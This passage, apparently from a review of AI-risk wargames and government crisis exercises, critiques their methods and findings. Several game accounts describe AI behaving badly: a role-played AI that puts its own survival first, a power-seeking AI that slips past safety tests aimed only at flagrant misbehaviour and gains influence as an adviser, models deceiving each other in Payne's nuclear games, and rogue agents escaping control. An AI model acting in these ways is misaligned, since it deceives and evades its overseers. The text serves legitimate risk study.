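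Saeri, who was not one of the facilitators, led the elicitation. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The group chose three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views. Each facilitator listed answers alone, then the three put them on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups and agreed on a label for each group. Writing alone first makes it harder for one person to steer the others, but these three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their answers were not independent.

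Most of the findings use words like "usually" and "often" instead of counts. The clearest pattern is that the technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players were already worried about AI safety in real life.

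This doesn't mean that players never slowed down. Some teams paused development before reaching the top of the technology tree, and the facilitators recall that this often led to better endings. In the published game, China spent years validating its system before fully deploying it, but by then it had no serious rival left. (It is unclear whether that game was one of the 43.)

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. Defecting was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Treaties drafted in a rush at the end often gave way to cyberattacks or war. The best endings came after years of trust-building and a treaty with strong verification, but even these typically depended on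 a final dice roll.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. A team could lead for the whole game and lose its advantage on the last turn because it had neglected security. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the second had a strong reason to steal from the first. The facilitators came to see a build-up of cyber power as more destabilising than a military build-up, because players could build cyber power in secret and had fewer qualms about using it.

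Crises became more frequent as the game went on. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and often fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and take over its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

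Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to a direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they considered this far better than a global catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic background, and as designers they pushed the stories in particular directions. The game leaves out start-ups as major actors, although small companies were behind much of the real progress in those years. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Eight games were fully remote. Of the rest, all but seven took place in Britain or the United States, and none took place in China. The study's finding that China usually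 behaved more predictably and responsibly than the United States is therefore mainly evidence of how Western players imagine China.

The sessions are decent evidence that people playing a game about an AI race will race, even if they worry about racing. They are weak evidence of how often real governments would do so, partly because the game was not a neutral test. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to players as one of the game's purposes. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

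### An exercise with someone playing the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising build AI and then roll dice for it. The project, which published *AI 2027*, has run the exercise more than 30 times, in sessions of about four hours with 8 to 14 people. According to the project, players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

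Play starts in April 2027 of the project's scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Players decide how to respond, but they can't test whether AI will progress that quickly or whether companies could protect their models, because the scenario settles both in advance. Most sessions end with superintelligence, all have included cyberattacks, and a few have ended in a world war.

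In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler, an AI researcher who had reviewed *AI 2027* before its publication, played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at building stronger AI.

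Adler began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued. He got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. The organisers use dice because they think nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the values their developers want. Adler also recognised that any plan he came up with was probably worse than a superintelligence's. The facilitator has to make up the difference by deciding how well the AI's schemes work, and players cannot check that judgement.

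Another player published an account of two sessions with different assumptions. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the competent, worried government, and it would accept neither extinction nor American dominance. Everyone else tried to behave as they would in real life. The AIs won that session easily, with the player acting as the AI drawing its goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

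The player explained that China had little to bargain with, because the United States had far more computing power and could carry on without a deal, accepting some risk of an AI takeover. By contrast, when the United States proposed the pause in the first session, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it.

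This account of leverage is plausible, but it rests on one session of each kind. The AI's goals and the players' skill may have differed between the two sessions, as well as which country was cautious. The second session began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, and a repeat with a bolder player might have ended differently.

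The "Optimal China" session also raised a concern about safety testing. The AI sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrantly bad behaviour, which this AI would not have engaged in, so they missed its power-seeking. The AI also gained influence early by advising people in power, since anyone who refused an AI adviser would have fallen behind. The whole result may depend on the AI's persuasiveness, which the player doubted real systems would match.

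### When the rules decide the answer

Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what follows from the players' actions. In a game about something familiar, such as a supply shortage, a facilitator can compare a ruling with past cases. But nobody has seen a government try to control a superintelligence, so whoever decides whether the attempt succeeds has to rely on their own theory of AI, and the game's ending will partly reflect that theory.

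Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, who designed Intelligence Rising, wrote in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) that the outcomes of the game's unstructured version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". The technology tree and the dice make rulings more consistent, but they also build the designers' views into the rules, where players may be less likely to question them.

In the roll for safety, for example, when several teams deploy transformative AI on the last turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented number). If one team deploys, the chance of a good ending is 70%. If two do, it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and if three do, it is about 34%. A facilitator who watched many such games would conclude that races are dangerous because they lead to several deployments.

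But that conclusion depends on rolling separately for each system. If alignment is a single scientific problem, solved either for everyone or for no one, then one roll should cover all the systems, and the chance would stay at 70% however many teams deployed. Real life probably lies somewhere between the two, and playing the game can't show where.

The table below shows, for several recurring results, what the rules supplied and what the players could decide. The first two columns draw on Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the third is an inference.

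| Recurring result | What the rules supplied | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lag behind companies | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Whether to act early |
| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China | American attempts face an extra check, for example to represent opposition in Congress | Whether to try it |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may secretly offer each party the chance to defect | Whether to accept |
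| Several deployments end badly | Each system gets its own safety roll, and one failure spoils the ending | Whether to deploy |

The third column contains findings that can surprise a game's designers. The finding that no team delayed deployment belongs there, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitators offered it. Even so, the game made deployment tempting, since teams had victory conditions to meet and players knew the session was nearly over. Players also faced none of the consequences that a real government would have to live with after its decision.

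Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong as evidence that players' decisions can be informative. In that research, people asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position were very bad at predicting decisions in conflicts. Groups that acted out the conflicts and interacted with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This supports taking players' choices seriously, though the evidence comes only from conflicts whose real outcomes researchers could check. It doesn't support using dice to decide whether an alignment technique works, because acting out the role of a president can't reveal that.

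Designers could publish their rules so that critics can see how a game led to its conclusions, but they have not always done so. After a game of Intelligence Rising was published, a reader asked for the complete rules and learned that many were still under development and known only to the developers. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's proposal for a new game, one commenter complained that the results of two similar games seemed to depend on the game master's quick, improvised rulings. Another asked to see the rules of the AI Futures exercise. Players who know the odds in advance may base their decisions on them instead of acting as their character would, but organisers could avoid this by releasing the rules after a session.

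Game designers could also vary the assumptions. One group of players might face a world where alignment is easy and another a world where it is hard, without either group being told which. If both groups race, the racing doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. It would be even better to have rival designers write the rules, including some who doubt that AI is an existential risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run such games so that they can compare results.

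Repeating a game reduces the effect of luck, so one unusual dice roll matters much less over 43 sessions than in a single session. But if the same people run every session with the same rules, any mistake in the rules will recur each time, and the results may look more reliable than they are.

After play, participants step out of their roles for a debrief, where they can challenge rulings. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator then reveals any secrets and asks players to record disagreements with how actions were chosen or resolved. These objections may be more useful than the game's ending, because each one shows where a player's threat model differs from the facilitator's.

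Organisers can also use a game to find questions, without drawing conclusions from its outcome. "Optimal China" raises the question of what a country with less computing power could offer a leading country that doesn't want to stop. Diplomats could study that question by other means, and it is worth asking even if every ruling in the session was wrong. A government can't conclude from the session that AIs will win if China leads the call for a pause.

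### Language models as players

Human players are expensive, and few experts will spend hundreds of afternoons on games. Some researchers have run many more games by using language models, which can play continuously, but whether the models can substitute for people is a separate question.

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a crisis game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave the same game to three OpenAI models and compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 actions.

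| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by humans |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 |

"About as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, so the true similarity may be smaller. The more capable models also matched humans on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so better models may not be better substitutes for humans.

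The discussions were even less lifelike. One model wrote the whole team's conversation, and its imaginary experts maintained what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. This is a serious defect in an exercise on AI risk, which is often meant to show how people with different beliefs would disagree.

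Newer models have some of the same problems. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. Their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about what an adversary might do. A game about an AI race has many rounds and many adversaries, so it would probably bring out these differences.

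But models don't always play peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from it. The models often tried to deceive each other. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

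Adding a deadline had a large effect on the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one, because it became far more aggressive when time was running out. Games about the AI race nearly always build towards a final turn, so an organiser who used models as players could get opposite results by choosing a different ending date. Payne used no human players and argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

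A more modest use of models is to test the game itself. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that change one feature at a time, such as the number of players, whether they can communicate, or whether the game has a fixed end. It studies strategic mechanisms and does not claim that models behave like human leaders. The designers of an AI-race game could test the safety roll in the same way, by having models play hundreds of games with separate rolls and hundreds with a shared one. They would then know whether the ending depends mostly on that rule before inviting any officials. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, an open-source project, already simulates an AI race without human players, though so far it offers only a proof of concept and preliminary test runs.

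Models can also help human players or act as facilitators. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, and used in games designed jointly with the CIA. In an April 2025 game, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants that had personalities such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, though the reported fractions imply that this was three of only four respondents.

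The system can also adjudicate by inventing consequences for moves that nobody planned for. Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up helps here, because a game needs plausible events that never happened. But in their tests, a small model, Mistral 7B, kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned personality called for something else. If a model with that habit decided whether a treaty held, players might conclude that diplomacy works when the outcome only reflected the model's bias. A human facilitator has biases too, but players can at least ask for the reasoning during the debrief and compare it with what they know of the facilitator's views. An organiser who uses a model could have several models and a few people judge the same move independently, and tell the players whenever the rulings differ.

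## Crisis exercises with government officials

In a crisis exercise, the players all advise one government during an emergency that the organisers have written in advance, rather than competing to build AI first. The organisers want to learn what officials would need to know, what they would want to do, and whether they would have the means to do it.

Most of the public evidence about AI crises comes from RAND. Rich Girven, who works on its exercises, wrote in late 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 person-hours of play, equivalent to about 13 people playing for two hours per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

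### The "Day After" format

RAND calls its exercise method "The Day After" and used it to study nuclear proliferation long before anyone applied it to AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise on information warfare that researchers ran six times in five months in 1995. In the fictional scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The researchers refined their ideas with each run.

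*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version in detail. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Each participant represents an assigned department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its head.

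The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The participants work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their recommendation from the first turn. Some sessions add backcasting, in which participants start from the crisis and work back to what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

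RAND writes both turns beforehand, so nothing participants recommend in the first can change the second. A group that shuts down half the country's robots faces the same second turn as one that does nothing. The main weakness of the race games was that the facilitator had to judge whether a plan would have worked. RAND's design avoids this, but it also means participants never find out that a plan was bad.

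In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which a bipartisan group from two House of Representatives committees played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government and reacted to each move. This is more realistic than a scripted opponent, provided that the designers' picture of Chinese behaviour is right.

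RAND sets its crises only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving so quickly that the researchers wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon. The organisers tell participants to assume that technology, politics and the country's weak points are much the same as today, unless the scenario specifies a change. This makes it harder for an official to assume that some agency will have built the right tool by then, so the gaps participants identify are gaps in what exists now. But it also makes the scenario odd, because AI agents can take over factories across the globe while little else has changed. Participants who think such agents are decades away have to suspend disbelief.

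Smith and colleagues chose to study crisis response because they think the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that the United States is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop in response to incidents, as it often has with other dangers. But in Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control, almost nothing useful can be done once the system exists. If that threat model is right, the backcasting may be the most valuable part of the session.

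### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

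A week later in the story, the government learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate or reveal their goals.

In all four sessions, participants spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

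- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

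So the same deaths in Los Angeles could lead the United States to mobilise against China or to ask for its help. Participants thought it would be very difficult to do both, since China would be unlikely to open its networks to a country preparing to fight it. Even in the cooperative response, they wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

Participants concluded that the government should invest in identifying attackers faster. That would help, but it wouldn't settle every argument. Suppose that mobilising against an innocent China would do 10 units of harm and cooperating with a guilty one would do 5 (both numbers are invented). If p is the probability that China is guilty, an adviser who accepts these numbers would mobilise only if 5p is greater than 10(1 − p), so p must be above two-thirds. An adviser who considers the two mistakes equally bad would mobilise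 if p is above one-half. If both put the probability at 60%, they will recommend opposite responses even though they agree about the evidence. Better evidence would lead them to the same recommendation only if it moved the probability above two-thirds or below one-half.

Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures resemble the "no regrets" policies from the Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota described, although the Ottawa participants compared five futures and RAND's players faced only one.

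The scenario withheld the attacker's identity and had the government considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems, so participants unsurprisingly discussed attribution and shutdowns. In every session, they doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown of connected machines. Nobody seemed to know which machines were most at risk, and companies, many of which might be abroad, would have to cooperate at short notice. In two sessions that used backcasting, participants considered building shutdown switches into such products in advance, but worried about security and civil rights. Some pointed out that the switches might have to be physical, because the agents could have compromised the software.

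### What participants missed and where they disagreed

In the second turn, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Participants in only one of the four sessions pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks this coordination would depend on. An organiser who ran only one session could easily have missed the problem, which is a good reason to repeat an exercise even when there are far too few sessions for statistics.

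All four groups also wanted to attack the rogue agents, but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They wanted to better understand what goals such an agent might have, partly so they could try to communicate with it.

In two sessions, participants discussed what the government should tell the public and disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some wanted a form of civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy machines that posed a risk. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy systems the country needed to recover. Both sides wanted a messaging plan. A list of desired playbooks (plans made in advance for who does what in a crisis) could therefore include "public messaging" without showing that participants wanted contradictory messages.

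Another playbook would cover developing defensive AI quickly during the crisis. In every session, at least some participants wanted such a plan, arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. The plan assumes that people can build a capable defensive AI and keep it under control while another AI is loose. It therefore relies on the optimists' view in one of the causal disputes Koçak and colleagues found between optimists and pessimists, which is whether good AI systems could contain bad ones.

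### Who played

RAND's table of participants counts current and former officials together. "Principals" are senior decision-makers, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations. The totals in the last row and column are sums of the other entries.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
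| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All participants | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Describing the results as the views of government officials would therefore be misleading.

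The mixture is useful because anything Smith and colleagues report from all the sessions happened both in a group made up entirely of officials and in one with a single official. The concern about attribution and the wish to cooperate with China against a rogue AI therefore don't seem to depend on whether officials or analysts are playing. Smith and colleagues don't identify the sessions for points that came up in only one or two, so readers can't tell whether officials raised them.

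The difference matters most when participants describe what the government can and can't do. A former deputy secretary who says that nobody can order a shutdown of the nation's delivery robots may be speaking from experience, but a junior analyst may be guessing, and someone would need to check the analyst's claim with the departments concerned.

RAND also did not choose the officials at random. It first looked for people whose current or last office dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by other invitees or its own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Those who gave up their time for a session on rogue AI were probably more willing than their colleagues to take the subject seriously. In a real crisis, the participants would be whoever held the relevant posts,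 including people who had never thought about AI. RAND included some policymakers without technical knowledge for this reason, but even they were interested in AI.

The choice of departments may have affected the findings too. RAND says it invited the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence community. It does not list the Department of Homeland Security as a whole, although that department defines the country's critical infrastructure sectors. Participants said they didn't know which infrastructure most needed protection, and used the department's list instead. Their uncertainty may partly reflect who attended rather than what the government knows.

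### Other crises and other disagreements

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report RAND published in the series, covers six sessions. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for support. The group has to decide how the United States should respond to each development.

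*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants have to respond to the pandemic and the race at the same time.

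*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025 with analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior officials. In the Cyber Surprise scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone companies, as well as Taiwan, where a typhoon is approaching. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive.

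The Business and Civil Society scenario is about economic disruption. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 games of this scenario and a similar one called Economic Crisis, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They had to consider how to keep the economy stable and preserve public trust if AI displaced workers much faster than governments could respond.

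| Scenario | What participants largely agreed on | What divided them or remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | The government needs to check technical claims for itself and have a framework for working with AI companies | Whether to race China or seek an understanding with it |
| Viral Uplift | Biological surveillance and early warning should come first | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them |
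| Cyber Surprise | Governments need playbooks before such a crisis | Whether China, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else was responsible |
| Business and Civil Society, Economic Crisis | AI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets can respond | Whether to adopt AI quickly to keep up with China or slow down to protect stability at home |

Two Moonshots comes closest to revealing participants' threat models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an entente with China. Predd and colleagues trace part of the split to disagreement over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a lasting advantage believed there was less time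 to act, and favoured an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Their judgement of the time available also depended on what they meant by "AGI".

The agreement about checking technical claims is therefore rather fragile, because the results could deepen the participants' disagreement about what to do. If government experts confirmed that the American company's system was AGI, a participant who fears China would want to help the company move faster, while one who fears the technology would want to start negotiating.

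The agreement in Viral Uplift looks more durable. Participants disagreed over whether AI amplifies existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and their answer probably affects how much they would restrict AI models. But a system that detects outbreaks early is useful either way, even if the next pandemic has nothing to do with AI. That may be why it came out as the highest priority.

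Participants in Cyber Surprise were very willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use America's remaining access to Chinese networks before losing it, and others suggested stealing the model. Part of this urgency came from the scenario, in which that access shrank daily, and participants knew that no real country would retaliate. Even so, they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify risking retaliation, which suggests how people with this background might reason.

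The economic games fit the format less well. A cyberattack happens in a day, whereas people could lose their jobs and influence over many years, as in Chin's account of gradual loss of control. A two-hour session has to compress those years into a crisis, which may make the problem seem more urgent than it would to officials living through it. RAND recommends emergency financial measures that take effect when job losses pass a set threshold, much like the trigger law in the earlier example.

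RAND's summaries sometimes present players' opinions as findings. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China ran a propaganda campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. According to the summary, players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. That may be true, but a two-hour game in which former officials, academics and law students play cabinet members can't establish it. That would require research on the people who receive such messages.

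Findings that recur across games also need careful interpretation. Players struggled to identify the attacker in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, but the designers had made this difficult in all three. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, including Business and Civil Society and Cyber Surprise, so some sessions may be counted in more than one RAND report, and the reports' totals can't simply be added together.

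RAND has also used other methods. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI might change relations between states, in which national leaders have to bring AGI into their own societies. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) set out a structured way to make decisions about AI that can carry out cyberattacks. They recommend more government expertise in AI and more resilient infrastructure, much as the Day After participants did. The agreement is reassuring, but the exercises and the paper both come from RAND, and the overlap suggests that some of these recommendations can be reached without an exercise.

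### Three exercises in Europe

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each country. That makes 45 to 60 officials, compared with 17 in all four Robot Insurgency sessions. (RAND has also run other games with European participants or settings, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 of them.)

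The officials played cabinet members in a country that had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model. Criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The scenario involved misuse, so participants didn't have to accept that an AI could escape human control.

In the first turn, the government had some power over the developer, but using it would be embarrassing and expensive. Ministers would have to admit that their oversight had failed and turn against a company they had promoted as a national asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks and depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

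In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Criminals can run it on their own computers, so the government can't solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. A cabinet that had lost political support by restricting FlowGPT might now see the criminals switch to the new model.

The two turns therefore provide a simple test of policies. A rule that makes publicly funded developers share information would help in the first turn but do little about the competitor in the second. Defending hospitals and power companies against cyberattacks would help in both, as it did in the two endings of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario. Independent experts who can evaluate AI models would also be useful in both, although in the second they could only tell the government how serious the problem was.

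Participants struggled to decide when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine problem for cybercrime agencies. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted to set thresholds in advance, review how exposed their infrastructure was, and create international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow. They also thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence.

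It was harder to decide whether to share intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or much more widely, including with potential adversaries. American participants had faced a version of this question in Robot Insurgency, where a rogue AI made them want to work with China. Criminals using an AI model are a more familiar enemy, and sharing what is known about them may help a hostile state copy their methods.

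### When the scenario has already settled the threat

Robot Insurgency stipulates that AI agents have escaped control. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" this risk because people often describe it as very large, although it is unclear what form it would take. After the expert announces at the start of the second turn that the agents are loose, all participants must respond, whether they had considered this likely or almost impossible. Participants with either view may ask for backup power systems and a direct line to Beijing. Their requests show gaps in the government's ability to respond, but not whether the participants believe the government will ever need to.

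The procedure that Smith and colleagues describe doesn't include asking participants how likely they thought the scenario was, so the exercise isn't evidence that American officials fear a robot uprising. The participants' remark that an effective response might be nearly impossible isn't evidence of this either, because they were talking about agents that the scenario assumed had already spread around the world.

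But the gaps don't depend on the story. An official can ask the companies and agencies involved whether the United States has a way to shut down a particular model of delivery robot quickly. Many of the gaps would also matter in other emergencies. A country that can't restore its water supply after an attack by AI agents probably can't restore it after an attack by a foreign army's hackers, so an official who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 0.1% could still reasonably pay for backup systems. A way to counterattack a rogue AI would be harder to justify to the same official, because its value depends almost entirely on that threat.

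How RAND records the sessions also affects the findings. Notetakers look for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so their notes will tend to produce lists of capabilities and playbooks. They also include needs that a discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then review the notes and decide which judgements mattered most. When participants wondered what a rogue agent wanted, for example, the analysts inferred that the government needed a way to study AI models rapidly. That inference is sensible, but someone else might have concluded that companies should not release models that nobody understands.

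A secure AI tool inside RAND synthesised the notes from the economic games before people reviewed them. This makes it practical to combine 26 sessions, but the summary could easily omit or understate a minority view, and a reviewer would notice only by going back to the original notes. Smith and colleagues at least state whether a point came up in one, two or all of their sessions, which is more precise than the "usually" and "often" in the Intelligence Rising study.

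Robot Insurgency was funded partly by donors such as Open Philanthropy, which also funded the debate between sceptics and concerned participants. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but donors may still affect which crises researchers have the money to study.

RAND accepts most of these limits deliberately. Senior officials rarely have a free day, so keeping the session to two hours with no preparation makes it possible to recruit them and to repeat the exercise with different groups. The researchers preferred a wide range of participants because nobody knows whose experience would be relevant in an AI crisis. They also think games suit problems whose structure people don't yet understand. They describe their report as an initial view, and Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

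These reasons are convincing if the purpose is to find overlooked problems, because one person who notices that the telephones won't work is useful whether or not that person is representative. The reasons are less convincing for Girven's broader hope that the sessions will show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Showing that would require a standard for a good decision and sessions that differ only in the speed of events. In Robot Insurgency, the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so even its four sessions weren't identical.

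Smith and colleagues propose a better test for later sessions, in which some participants would be able to identify the attacker quickly or would have better-protected infrastructure, to see whether this helped them respond. They might also give participants a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. If a group knows within an hour that China is not responsible but still can't agree on what to ask of Beijing, then faster attribution is not enough on its own.

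## Measuring whether understanding became more shared

The follow-up test that Smith and colleagues propose could show whether officials respond better when they can identify an attacker quickly, but not whether participants understand one another better by the end of the session. To find that out, organisers have to ask each participant the same questions before and after the session, privately and in writing. They also have to decide which kind of shared understanding they are looking for.

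| What to measure | How an organiser could do it | What a change would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short quiz on terms and facts | Participants have more vocabulary in common |
| Probability estimates | One written number each | Someone was persuaded |
| Spread between participants | The scatter of those numbers | They agree more, or less, about the odds |
| Stating an opponent's model | Each writes out the other side's case | They understand each other's assumptions |
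| Similarity of causal maps | Count the arrows that two maps share | They agree more, or less, about causes |
| Policy preferences | Each ranks the same list of measures | They agree more, or less, about action |
| Persistence | Ask everything again some months later | The change lasted, or it didn't |

Only the quiz and the test of whether participants can state an opponent's model measure shared understanding in the strict sense. The others measure persuasion, agreement or how long an effect lasts. Probability estimates are the easiest to collect and make the best headline, so it is tempting to report only those.

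### Drawing an opponent's map

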